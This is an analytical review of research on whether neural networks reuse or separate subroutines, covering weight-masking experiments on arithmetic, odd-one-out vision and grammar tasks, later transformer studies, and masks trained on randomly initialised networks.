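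The later layers did share weights substantially when Csordás and colleagues initialised each new mask to favour weights from the previous task. They set the initial probability of keeping a weight to about 0.88 for those weights and 0.27 for unused ones. The old weights were therefore usable, but training needed this bias to reuse them. Outside such an experiment, people usually don't know which weights to favour.

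### Image classes with weights of their own

Researchers generally expect image classifiers to rely on features that many classes share. Csordás and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one mask trained on all ten classes and ten masks each trained with one class left out. They used the all-class mask for the last layer in every case, so the omitted class kept its connections to its output unit and any drop in accuracy had to come from the layers that detect features.

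In a simple convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40–60%. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network that classified 93% of validation images correctly, it fell by close to 100% for some classes. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell little. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the simple network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often have a blue background.

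These results show that each class depends on some weights that the other classes don't need, but not that each class has its own complete detector. A mask trained without airplanes isn't penalized for making "airplane" a less likely answer for every picture, and removing a few weights might be enough to do that.

### The routing explanation

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is rare because ordinary networks have difficulty learning to route data, that is, to move data unchanged to the right module. In an ordinary layer, the weights that pass data on also transform them. The network could use the first pair's adder for c and d only if its early layers delivered those numbers in the same format as a and b. The experiment with copied weights shows that suitable weights exist, but training doesn't seem to find them.

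The same results could also mean that reuse offered the networks too little benefit. In a network with thousands of spare units, learning addition twice doesn't reduce accuracy on the training examples. Sharing between the scrambled-digit tasks rose when capacity ran out, which fits this explanation. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) pruned networks trained on functions built from smaller ones and found that pruning uncovered a reused function more often when more outputs depended on it, so two uses may be too few for reuse to develop.

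However, later experiments that made routing easier support the explanation. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) tested transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on applying a chain of lookup tables to a symbol. Chains had up to five tables in training and nine or ten in the test. Although the transformers already used the same weights at every layer, one scored only 23% on the longer chains. Adding a copy gate, which lets data pass through a layer unchanged, raised its score to 99%. When the tables appeared in the reverse order, the gate raised accuracy only from 13% to 19%. Solving both orders perfectly also required a form of attention that favours the nearest match, so the network needed help finding the right data as well as preserving them.

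Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *CTL++*, looked directly for mismatched formats. They divided the tables into two groups. In one version of the task, training chains used tables from a single group, while test chains alternated between groups. The transformer and the Neural Data Router both averaged 75%, with large differences between runs. In a failed run, the Neural Data Router represented the symbol "6" differently depending on which group it came from, so tables in one group had never received that symbol in the other group's format during training. Successful runs had a single representation for each symbol. The mismatch in the failed run is close to what the routing explanation predicts, and it shows that a copy gate doesn't guarantee a common format.

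Dietz and Klakow (2024), in *Block-Operations*, built a network that divides its activations into blocks and can move whole blocks unchanged. They adapted the double-addition task so that reuse would affect accuracy. The network had to return the last digit of the sum of either the first or the second pair of digits. Training covered all combinations for the first pair, but in the second pair one number was always between 0 and 4 and the other between 5 and 9. A network that uses one adder for both pairs should handle the missing combinations. Ordinary feedforward networks scored 0% on them, while networks with block routing averaged 20.5%, and 25 of 240 runs reached 100%. Routing seems to be an obstacle, but even a network designed for it usually failed to learn perfect reuse. Dietz and Klakow also inferred reuse from the answers and did not use masks to check for it.

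Dietz and Klakow's version of the scrambled-digit task suggests more clearly that learning to route is the slow part. They cut each MNIST image into four strips, arranged the strips in eight different ways and left some digits out of the training data for some arrangements. The block-routing network reached 94.5% test accuracy after 25,000 training steps and 98.5% after 250,000. When they pushed it towards the correct rearrangement for the first 300 steps, it reached 98.4% by step 25,000. However, a transformer scored 97.7% in the long run, apparently by averaging the strips and recognizing digits from the mixture, so high accuracy on this task doesn't require undoing the rearrangement.

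Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a feedforward network to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with a penalty that drives unneeded weights towards zero. For each function, they then kept the weights whose individual removal most changed its output. They fed a and the result of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork, which gave a(a + b) without retraining. With the two strongest penalties shown, this combination was at least as accurate as the full network on that function. The subnetworks could therefore be reused once the experimenters themselves had converted the intermediate result back to the input format and sent it to the right place. According to the routing explanation, ordinary networks struggle to learn these steps.

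The same network also fits the earlier pattern of sharing. Its five functions had common inputs but separate outputs, and its early layers served several functions while its later layers specialized. The penalty strengthened this specialization. On an index of how concentrated each weight's influence is on one function, the median for the last hidden block was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong one.

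### Whether attention provides the routing

Csordás and colleagues argue that attention doesn't solve the routing problem, even though it lets each position in a transformer collect information from other positions. In a × b + c × d, a transformer can carry out both multiplications in the same layer, at different positions and with the same weights. In a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so it must learn multiplication again.

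A network that applies the same layer repeatedly avoids this duplication, but Csordás and colleagues see another difficulty. Attention moves whole vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each position, and can't rearrange the entries inside one. In the double-addition task, all four numbers arrive in a single vector, so attention couldn't move c and d to the places that a and b occupy. Attention would work better if each vector held one concept, but the right unit can change during a task. For example, sorting pairs of numbers by their first member requires access to that member while keeping each pair together.

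Research on two-step questions has largely confirmed the argument about layers. For example, a model that knows who Barack's wife is and when Michelle was born may have to give the year Barack's wife was born. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) examined transformers that were trained on such questions well past the point of fitting the training data. The lower layers stored the individual facts, and the upper layers stored a second copy of only those facts that had served as a second step in training. The models failed to combine facts they had seen only in isolation, because the upper layers held no copy of them. Sharing weights between layers helped with these cases, and *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) likewise contrasts ordinary transformers with weight-sharing ones that can combine facts in unseen cases after long training.

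Still, it is hard to supply the missing copy through the data alone. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) kept the architecture fixed and presented individual facts at the position where the second step takes place, but the models did not use them in new combinations.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) is more favourable to attention. A module can only be expected to work on inputs like those it received in training. Attention makes unfamiliar inputs less likely because it adds up the items it collects, so their order need not matter, and because it usually draws on only a few positions. This is a good reason to expect attention to help with reuse inside a layer, but it does not solve the a × b × c problem.

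### Separation and reuse in larger transformers

Language models seem to separate very different functions. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found that circuits for arithmetic were generally distinct from those for purely linguistic tasks. Even when both tasks involved working out the structure of an expression, the circuit for one task could not solve the other.

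The evidence on reuse is more mixed. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, inserted a trained addition network into a larger one and trained the result on both operations. In a sample model, 88% of the 48 inserted components were used for addition, 83% for subtraction with a positive answer and 60% for subtraction with a negative answer. Models trained from scratch also had components that were used for both operations. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that the circuits for two different language tasks in GPT2-Medium shared about 78% of their attention heads. Both studies counted whole components, which contain many weights, so two functions could share a component but use different weights within it. Addition and subtraction also use the same input and output symbols, a condition that encouraged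 sharing in the original experiments too.

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a closer counterpart to double addition in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 language models the same problems in numerals and in words, and defined the circuit for each format as the 1% of units that contributed most to the answers. The numeral and English circuits had an average IoU of 0.145, so they shared about a quarter of their units. Two random sets of that size would have an IoU of about 0.005. The numeral circuit's IoU was only 0.078 with the Spanish circuit and 0.069 with the Italian one. Median accuracy fell in the same order, from 87.4% with numerals to 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. When a problem in words barely engaged the numeral circuit, the models almost always got it wrong. Engaging the circuit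 made a correct answer more likely but didn't guarantee one.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found much stronger signs of reuse in three Llama-3 models that solved problems written as symbols, Python code and stories. A compact set of neurons contributed to the answers in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. But Naganna and colleagues looked only at later layers and at the last position before the answer, which was a single number in every format. The experiments of Csordás and colleagues would lead one to expect sharing so close to a common output. The copied activations also came from a run on the same numbers, so they may have carried a finished answer. The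 repair is therefore better evidence for a shared way of representing answers than for a shared mechanism for adding.

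## Odd-one-out tasks in vision and language models

The odd-one-out tasks of Lepori and colleagues require a network to combine two subroutines to find the correct answer, whereas Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply, with each example needing only one of the two operations. The odd-one-out tasks also extend the question from arithmetic to pictures and sentences.

### Four items and one exception

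Three visual rules each combine two of three subroutines: insideness, contact and the number of shapes. The rules are inside-contact, number-contact and inside-number, so each subroutine appears in two of them. The network turns each of the four pictures into a list of 128 numbers, compares each pair of pictures by taking the dot product of their lists, and picks the picture least similar to the others. It is trained only on which picture is the odd one out, without labels such as "inside" or "touching", so the training signal does not directly require a separate insideness detector.

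Lepori and colleagues built separate sets of examples for training the base model, training the masks and testing. For the inside-contact rule, they look like this:

| Use | Three ordinary pictures | Odd picture |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | Inside and touching | Breaks at least one condition |
| Training the insideness mask | Inside, contact varies | Not inside, contact varies |
| Training the contact mask | Touching, insideness varies | Not touching, insideness varies |
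| Testing insideness | Inside and touching | Touching but not inside |
| Testing contact | Inside and touching | Inside but not touching |

Both masks are evaluated on the same two tests, with the roles swapped. The insideness test is the target test for the insideness mask and the other test for the contact mask. If one test is easier to fail than the other, the difference will therefore help one mask's results and hurt the other's.

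The language tasks use four sentences instead of four pictures. Three of the sentences follow a rule of grammatical agreement and one breaks it. In English, a singular subject takes a singular verb even when a plural noun stands between them, as in "the key to the cabinets is missing". A reflexive pronoun such as "herself" or "themselves" must also match the noun it refers to, a relation linguists call reflexive anaphora. The network for these tasks was BERT-Small, a smaller version of the language model BERT.

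### Which networks learned the rules

For the visual tasks, Lepori and colleagues used ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, which has the same layout but more channels in its layers. For each combination of network and rule, they trained three base models from different random weights, then trained three masks per subroutine on each base model. This gives nine masks per subroutine, but from only three trained networks. Repeating the mask search on one base model shows how stable the search is, but gives little evidence of how the results would change if the base model were retrained.

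The study also tested vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use attention to relate them. These networks never learned the tasks, so there was no competent base model to analyze. The positive results in vision therefore all come from two closely related convolutional networks. It remains unknown whether a transformer that learned the tasks would split them into parts in the same way.

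Not every ResNet learned its rule either. In a footnote, Lepori and colleagues put the accuracy of all their networks above 99%, but their table lists one ResNet-50 at 75.9% on inside-contact. A network that had learned insideness but nothing about contact would score 75% if the three kinds of odd picture were equally common. It would find the odd picture in the two-thirds of examples where that picture lacked insideness, and guess correctly in a quarter of the rest (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4). A network that had learned only contact would score the same. The match may be a coincidence, but if this network did lack one of the subroutines, it would be a poor subject for testing how a network separates the two.

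### Subnetworks pass and ablations often fail

The main measure is accuracy on the target test minus accuracy on the other test. Before subtracting, Lepori and colleagues raise any accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, to 25%. If an ablated model scored 12% on the target test and 31% on the other, this clamping would change the difference from −19 points to −6. Clamping prevents a network that scores below chance from counting as more damaged than one that guesses at random. It also hides some information, since a network that picks the right picture less often than chance must still be responding to something about it.

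Lepori and colleagues tested 16 effects in subnetworks and 16 in ablated models, one for each subroutine in each combination of network and rule. The subnetworks did significantly better on the target test in all 16 cases. The ablated models showed a significant effect at the 5% level in only eight.

The subnetwork result is the less surprising of the two, because mask training optimizes for something close to the difference in performance between the tests. A failure would have been informative, but success mainly confirms that the search for a mask worked. Mask training does not optimize the ablated model, so if that model loses insideness and keeps contact, the pattern comes from how the base model distributed its computation, or at least from which weights the mask happened to take.

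Eight of the 16 effects were significant, which is still far more than chance would produce. If ablation had no selective effect anywhere, about one test in 20 would be significant, or 0.8 of the 16. Some of these networks do seem to contain subroutines that can be removed separately. The paper's abstract concludes that models "often" solve subroutines with modular subnetworks, and "often" is fair given that half the effects were significant.

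A double dissociation is harder to show because it requires a significant effect for both subroutines of a rule. The 16 effects form eight pairs. In one pair, ResNet-50 on number-contact, ablation worked for contact but not for number. The other seven significant effects fall among the remaining seven pairs, so at most three of those pairs can have two significant effects. The results therefore give much stronger support to the claim that single subroutines are often separable than to the claim that whole rules usually split into two removable parts.

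### Contact without number

The number-contact result has at least three explanations. The simplest is that the network has a contact module but also uses its number weights for contact. Removing the contact weights would then leave performance on number intact, while removing the number weights would hurt performance on both.

Contact may instead be the more fragile skill. Let s be the extra loss that an ablation causes in the subroutine it targets, and f the extra loss that contact suffers from any damage. If both ablations do similar damage, the difference between the target test and the other test is −(s + f) for the contact mask and f − s for the number mask. With s = 15 points and f = 20, the differences are −35 and +5, so contact passes and number fails even though the network separates both subroutines equally well. With s = 0 and f = 20, they are −20 and +20, so contact still appears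 to pass even though the network doesn't separate the subroutines at all. Averaging the two differences cancels f and leaves −s, so the average is useful to report alongside the separate results.

The assumption of similar damage does not hold here, so the third explanation becomes relevant. Lepori and colleagues' table of mask sizes lists between 6 and 8 million weights for the contact subnetwork in two of the three ResNet-50 models, although they describe it as small. The number subnetwork has fewer than 0.7 million in the same two models. There, the contact masks covered only the fourth stage of the network and the layers after it, and kept roughly 31–41% of about 19.4 million weights. The number masks covered the whole network and kept less than 3% of about 28 million weights.

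Removing the contact subnetwork therefore deletes around a third of the late layers. This hurts performance on number less than performance on contact, which is quite strong evidence that the two don't depend on all the same late weights. Removing the number subnetwork leaves almost the entire network in place, including any second way of counting shapes that the mask did not need. So the failure for number might reflect a backup method rather than entanglement, and the accuracies behind the difference would show whether it does.

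The mask sizes can't show which subroutine needs more of the network, because the two kinds of mask covered different layers and their sizes also depend on the search settings.

### Choosing the masks by their result

The masks covered different layers because Lepori and colleagues chose the settings separately in each case. They kept whichever of 24 settings brought the ablated model closest to the predicted pattern on validation examples, then tested the chosen masks on new examples. The new examples guard against overfitting to the validation set, but choosing settings by how well they match the prediction could still bias the results towards it.

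Suppose a network does not tend to separate its subroutines, and the true differences for the ablated models from the 24 settings vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. If these differences are normally distributed, the best of the 24 will on average be about 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, or almost 20 points in the predicted direction. Testing on new pictures would not remove this difference, because it comes from the chosen mask and not from the validation pictures. The real selection effect was somewhat milder, because only settings that produced a 90% accurate subnetwork were eligible and different settings probably produced related masks, but it still favored the predicted direction.

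The results for all 24 settings would give a fairer picture. The separation would be robust if most settings produced the predicted pattern, but would depend on a lucky choice of setting if only one or two did.

Eight of the 16 ablation effects were not statistically significant, even though the procedure had favoured masks that would produce such effects. This selection makes the eight failures stronger evidence against strong modularity than they would otherwise be. Some may still be real effects that the test was too weak to detect with only three base models per case.

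Selection of this kind has not gone away. Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the attention heads behind four visual skills, such as counting and judging positions, in three models that take both pictures and text. A head becomes a candidate for a skill if its contribution to that skill is large enough and exceeds its largest contribution to any other skill by a factor λ. Li and Li then choose the λ that maximizes

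separability = effect on the target skill − largest effect on any other skill

and report separability as a main result. On this measure their method beat the strongest alternative by between 13.75 and 24.80 points, depending on the model. An advantage on the quantity a method optimizes is to be expected, so the size of the lead says less than it seems to.

Their procedure has two safeguards worth copying. First, for every set of heads, they draw random heads matched in number, layer range and position in the text, and subtract the effect of disturbing those. This removes the damage that any intervention of that size would cause, but not the advantage of searching for the best λ. Second, they check the heads on a different kind of task that needs two skills together. Disturbing the heads for the two required skills should hurt performance more than disturbing the heads for two irrelevant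 ones.

Li and Li also measure whether skills combine. They take the loss of performance from disturbing the heads for both required skills and subtract the larger of the two losses from disturbing one set alone. If disturbing the counting heads lowers performance by 20 points, the positioning heads by 30 and both sets by 45, the score is 15 before correction for the number of heads. This makes sense when each ablation does partial damage. But if a task strictly requires both skills, completely removing either one should already ruin performance, and removing the other would add nothing. The score would then be zero even though both skills are necessary, so a low score isn't good evidence against composition.

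### Where two masks overlap

Mask overlap measures separation without relying on accuracy after ablation. Lepori and colleagues' most detailed overlap comparison uses one ResNet-50 trained on inside-number. Repeated insideness masks had an IoU near 0.97, which means that two masks of equal size would share about 98% of their weights. For repeated number masks, the IoU fell as low as 0.13, which corresponds to about 23% of weights shared.

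The IoU between the insideness and number masks was mostly below 0.13 until the final layers, where it rose. The arithmetic networks showed similar sharing near their outputs. Some overlap at the end is unsurprising, because both subroutines have to influence the same 128 numbers that represent a picture. The low overlap in earlier layers is more interesting, because both subroutines start from the same pixels and could have used the same intermediate features through much more of the network.

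The number masks may have varied because the network has several interchangeable ways of computing number. Such redundancy would also fit the failed number ablation in the number-contact networks, though those are different networks and the connection is only a guess. Insideness seems to have one clear location that the search finds every time. The overlap data suggest that one subroutine in a network can be sharply localized while the other is diffuse, which a single modularity score for the whole network would hide.

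### Sentences and the effect of pretraining

Lepori and colleagues also compared networks that started from random weights with networks that had first gone through self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns general patterns from unlabelled data. BERT, for example, learns by filling in words removed from a text. Pretraining made BERT-Small's solutions more modular, but not ResNet-50's.

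Language pretraining may supply ready-made grammatical parts. Registering whether nouns and verbs are singular helps a model fill in missing words, and the agreement tasks could reuse that knowledge. Ordinary picture pretraining doesn't give insideness or contact the same importance. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, however, because it compared one small language network with one vision network, which differ in architecture and data as well as in what pretraining taught them.

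The comparison is also limited on the singular anaphora rule, where two of the three pretrained BERT-Small models reached only 65.5% and 63.5%. A network that hasn't learned a rule may well contain separable parts, but they can't be parts of a working solution. Only one pretrained model had learned this rule well enough to make the test meaningful.

The language subroutines may also not be grammatical. Lepori and colleagues note in an appendix that a network can solve the sentence tasks by attending to the second word. In "the key to the cabinets is missing", the second word is the subject, and its form shows whether it is singular. A network that used this shortcut would not have to work out which noun governs the verb, so it could ignore the structure that makes long-distance agreement interesting. Its subnetworks might still be separate and the ablation might still succeed, but the separated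 part would only detect the form of a word at a fixed position, which is too little to call a grammatical subroutine.

This also suggests a less impressive explanation for the benefit of pretraining. Pretrained word representations already distinguish "key" from "keys", so a mask might need only a few weights to detect the difference at one position. Sentences with varied openings, such as "near the cabinets, the key is missing", would distinguish the two explanations, because the second word would no longer determine the answer.

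Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires naming the subroutines in advance. They also note that interpreting a trained mask requires ablations and control networks, which is why they repeated the procedure on untrained networks. They leave the relation between structural compositionality and compositional generalization to future work. More broadly, they suggest that networks may learn to be compositional, "obviating the need for specialized symbolic mechanisms". The experiments support the first half of this suggestion better than the second. Separating two yes-or-no questions is modest compared with what symbolic systems do, such as applying one rule to any item that fits it, which these tasks did not test.

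### Different measures, different verdicts

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached more pessimistic conclusions about ordinary training in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, which continued the work on small networks that draw pictures such as a skull, a butterfly or an apple. They changed one weight at a time by a small amount and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The compositional score is the fraction of nonzero weights for which the answer is yes. After pruning with three standard methods, the networks scored 0.00 on all three pictures. Removing neurons whose activity closely resembled another neuron's, and then training further, always gave scores above zero. The score also peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

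Do and colleagues infer that gradient training rarely finds compositional solutions, which seems to contradict the eight successful ablations. Both findings could be right, though, because the two measures are so different. A weight passes the skull test if changing it leaves a recognizable skull, so a weight that does nothing would also pass. The test doesn't measure whether one part of the drawing survives when another is removed. A network could keep insideness and contact in separate weights and still produce nonsense whenever a single weight changed.

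How the base model is trained also affects how easily its functions separate. Shi and colleagues, whose multitask arithmetic networks appeared in the previous section, compared networks trained with and without a penalty on the size of the weights. Without a penalty, the subnetworks for single functions were large and diffuse, and they only partly preserved those functions. A moderate penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights to exactly zero, made the subnetworks much smaller while keeping their accuracy close to the full network's. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without eliminating them, did not have this effect. How cleanly a task appears to split into subnetworks can therefore depend on the choice of weight penalty, a routine training decision unrelated to the subroutines.

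The shape of a neuron's response can affect whether a network can be separated into parts. Saha and colleagues could separate the recurrent networks that used tanh, which levels off at both ends, only after rotating the neural activity. Networks with softplus, which is nearly flat for negative inputs and keeps rising for positive ones, scored 0.59 on the same index without rotation. Some of the eight missing ablation effects might likewise reflect subroutines that a weight mask can't isolate, so those cases are best counted as undecided.

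### Later uses of the method

Most studies that build on "Break It Down" use its masking method but omit part of its test. Some use its conclusion as a starting point. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), for example, cites the modular solutions as a reason to look inside a transformer for a subnetwork that generalizes.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) applied the masking used on BERT-Small to larger language models, with up to about a billion weights. It looked for the weights that predict the next word from the current word alone. A table of word pairs, or bigrams, gives these predictions, so the mask has an exact target. In every model, the subnetwork's surprisal (the negative log of the probability it assigned to each word) correlated above 0.95 with that of the bigram table. About 10 million weights were enough at every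 model size. In the largest model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the word embeddings reached a correlation of 0.959.

Removing the bigram subnetwork damaged the models so badly that they repeated a single frequent word. Removing a random set of weights of the same size, spread over the same parts of the network, had almost no effect, so the number of weights removed does not alone explain the damage. Chang and Bergen also trained a second mask to preserve as much of the full model's behaviour as possible. In the largest model, this mask kept 0.93% of the weights and included 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

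This is good evidence that the models depend on the bigram weights, but not that they are structurally compositional, because there was no second ability that the ablation could have left intact. The models' other abilities seem to depend on the bigram subnetwork, and the test for separate parts was not designed to detect that kind of dependence. Chang and Bergen's distinction between two kinds of circuit also helps interpret the odd-one-out results. A circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere is sufficient but not necessary, while one that performs a single step of a longer computation is necessary but not sufficient.

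*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* reports almost complete overlap between the subnetworks for different tasks. The network steers a simulated vehicle towards a crab, a shell or an octopus, with extra inputs to indicate the target. Of the weights used by at least one mask, 98.23% belonged to the masks for all targets, and only 1.45% were specific to one task. About 85% of those task-specific weights led from the inputs that indicate the target. The figures were similar in a simpler grid world, at 96.84% and 1.58%.

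It makes sense for the network to share its steering across targets and use a small part to select the target, since the vehicle has to move in the same way whatever it is looking for. But the masks removed only about a third of the weights in the underwater network and an eighth in the grid world. Each mask was trained to reproduce the full network's estimates for one target, and only a general penalty on size discouraged keeping weights that only other targets needed. If that penalty was weak, it would produce this overlap. The underwater network also performed rather poorly and about equally on all its tasks, which makes specialization hard to see. The study leaves ablation to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the network could still search for the octopus after losing the part that selects the crab.

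*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (September 2026) comes closer to testing the part of a network that a mask leaves out. It applied masks to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two networks pretrained on speech, for tasks such as recognizing vowels, keywords and emotions. The loss has three terms. One rewards the circuit for reproducing the right outputs, one rewards small masks, and one pushes the complement, everything outside the circuit, towards assigning equal probability to every answer. Because the search optimizes for the complement's failure, that failure is weaker evidence than in "Break It Down", where the ablated model wasn't trained to fail. The study also doesn't check whether removing the circuit for vowels would leave keyword recognition intact, so it can't show that the two are separate.

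What it does provide is a revealing comparison with masks on networks whose weights were random. These are the test accuracies for Wav2Vec 2.0:

| Task | Full pretrained network | Circuit in pretrained network | Circuit in random network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vowels | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| Consonants | 48.1% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| Keywords | 89.8% | 94.1% | 77.7% |
| Emotions | 59.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
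| Fake speech | 92.0% | 88.7% | 89.0% |

On four of the five tasks, the circuit in the pretrained network clearly beats the one in the random network, so pretraining has put something useful into the weights. The advantage disappears for fake speech detection. The vowel results cast the most doubt on reading a circuit as part of the original computation. Deleting weights raised the pretrained network's accuracy by 30 points, and masking the random network produced a better vowel classifier than the whole pretrained network with its trained output layer. At least part of the ability in these circuits must therefore have come from the search for the mask, and the study itself compares the extra capacity that masks provide to a limited form of fine-tuning.

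## Masks trained on untrained networks

Mask training freezes the base model's weights but still adjusts millions of numbers to fit labelled examples, so it can create a function as well as uncover one. For example, a neuron might add the brightness of the pixel on its left and subtract the brightness of the pixel on its right, which makes it respond to an edge between them. Deleting the second weight makes the neuron detect brightness on the left, which the original network may never have done. An insideness mask might build its detector in the same way. Masks trained on random weights show how much a mask can create, because a random network has learned nothing and any ability must come from the choice of which weights to keep.

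### Accurate subnetworks in random networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues came across this effect in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) while studying a pruning procedure by Frankle and Carbin. The procedure trains a network, deletes the weights that end up smallest, resets the others to their initial random values and trains again. Zhou and colleagues found that before the second round of training, the reset network classified nearly 40% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

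Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weights close to zero at the end of training have often moved towards zero during training, so pruning them completes that change. To test this, they set pruned weights to zero only if they had moved towards it, and left the other pruned weights at their initial values. The retrained networks did about as well as under the usual procedure when pruning was light and better when it was heavy, and they concluded that "masking is training".

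They then trained masks directly on random weights, which raised accuracy on MNIST to 95.3%. Accuracy improved further when they gave every weight in a layer the same size, keeping only its random sign, and when they scaled up the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues extended the result to ImageNet in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). Their method gives each weight a score, keeps a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring weights in each layer and adjusts the scores with a straight-through gradient. A random Wide ResNet-50 masked to 30% of its weights (20.6 million) matched a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. The table compares the best masks from the two studies with ordinary training of the same architectures.

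| Data and network | Trained mask, random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST, feedforward | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, Wide ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 78.1% |

Ramanujan and colleagues give a reason to expect such subnetworks. Let q be the small probability that a given subnetwork works well, and S the number of subnetworks. If subnetworks were independent, the probability that none works would be (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. They share weights, so they aren't independent, but the argument still implies that masks should work best when they keep about half the weights, because that allows the most possible masks. For example, there are 252 ways to keep five of ten weights but only 10 ways to keep one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy was highest when masks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights.

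Later work proved that these subnetworks exist. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) showed that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork about as accurate as any given target network with bounded weights. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) showed that the random network can be much smaller than the first proof required, larger than the target by only a logarithmic factor. The proof approximates each target weight by adding up a subset of random numbers. Given 0.70, −0.40, 0.35, 0.12 and −0.90, for example, one can make 0.42 by keeping 0.70, −0.40 and 0.12. Ten numbers have 1,024 subsets, and each further number doubles the count, so the error shrinks quickly as numbers are added. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for attention and for transformers without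 normalization layers.

However, *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) notes that the subnetworks in nearly all the earlier proofs are roughly as large as the random networks that contain them. Those proofs therefore don't show that a mask can build a function from a thousandth of the weights, about the fraction that some of the BERT-Small masks kept.

Two other experiments separate the effect of the search from that of the weights. *Slot Machines* (2021) gave each connection a small set of fixed random values and trained only the choice among them. A small network reached 97.0% on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight. *Double-Scoring* compared trained and random masks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. Random masks that kept 10% of an untrained network's weights scored 8.9%, about the same as guessing. Masks of the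 same size trained with Ramanujan and colleagues' method scored 77.7%. Both kinds of mask were applied to random weights, so the difference came from the search.

### How much information a mask can hold

One BERT-Small mask in *Break It Down* kept 11,374 of 12,845,056 weights. The number of ways to choose k weights from N is N! / (k!(N − k)!), and the base-2 logarithm of this number is the amount of information, in bits, that the choice can hold. When k is much smaller than N, the logarithm is close to

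k × log₂(eN/k)

where e is about 2.718. Here N/k is about 1,129, so each kept weight contributes about 11.6 bits and the whole mask can hold about 132,000.

The mask for pronoun form in plural reflexive sentences was trained on 2,500 examples. Each example has one of four possible answers, so its label carries at most 2 bits, and all the labels together carry at most 5,000 bits. The mask can hold 26 times that much information. The choice of which weights to keep would hold less information than the labels only if the mask kept fewer than about 300 weights.

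Having the capacity to learn a task doesn't prove that a mask has learned it. Many different masks produce the same behaviour, so the number of masks overstates the number of functions they can express, and gradient descent may never reach most of them. Lepori and colleagues tested their masks on separate examples. A mask that had only stored 2,500 answers would have to guess on new sentences, so high accuracy there rules out memorization.

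The calculation doesn't rule out a mask that learned the rule, because the rule can take far fewer than 5,000 bits to describe. In the example sentences of *Break It Down*, the pronoun is always the last word, so a subnetwork only needs to distinguish "themselves" from "himself" and "herself" at the end of a sentence. Even an untrained BERT represents different words by different vectors, so a mask might only have to make an existing difference larger. If a mask's capacity is very small, the calculation can therefore show that the mask didn't learn the rule, but a mask with a large capacity has to be tested by experiment.

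### The random-model control

Lepori and colleagues repeated their mask training on untrained ResNet-50 and BERT-Small networks, then ablated the resulting subnetworks. The untrained networks also yielded subnetworks that did better on the target test than on the other test, so a network that has never learned the task can pass the first half of the test for structural compositionality.

After ablation, untrained ResNet-50 networks fell to chance on both tests. Ablated BERT-Small networks often scored high on the target test and low on the other, the opposite of the predicted pattern. The table shows whether trained and untrained networks differed significantly, at the 5% level, in their accuracy on the target test minus their accuracy on the other.

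| Network and rule | Subroutine | Subnetworks differ | Ablated models differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, inside-contact | Insideness | No | No |
| ResNet-50, inside-contact | Contact | No | No |
| ResNet-50, inside-number | Insideness | No | Yes |
| ResNet-50, inside-number | Number | No | Yes |
| ResNet-50, number-contact | Contact | No | Yes |
| ResNet-50, number-contact | Number | No | No |
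| BERT-Small, subject and verb | Subject | Yes | Yes |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | Verb | Yes | Yes |
| BERT-Small, reflexive pronouns | Pronoun | Yes | Yes |
| BERT-Small, reflexive pronouns | Antecedent | No | Yes |

In seven of the ten cases, subnetworks from trained and untrained base models did not differ significantly. Finding an insideness subnetwork in a ResNet-50 is therefore very weak evidence that the ResNet-50 used one, though there were too few base models to show that trained and untrained networks are equally good sources of subnetworks.

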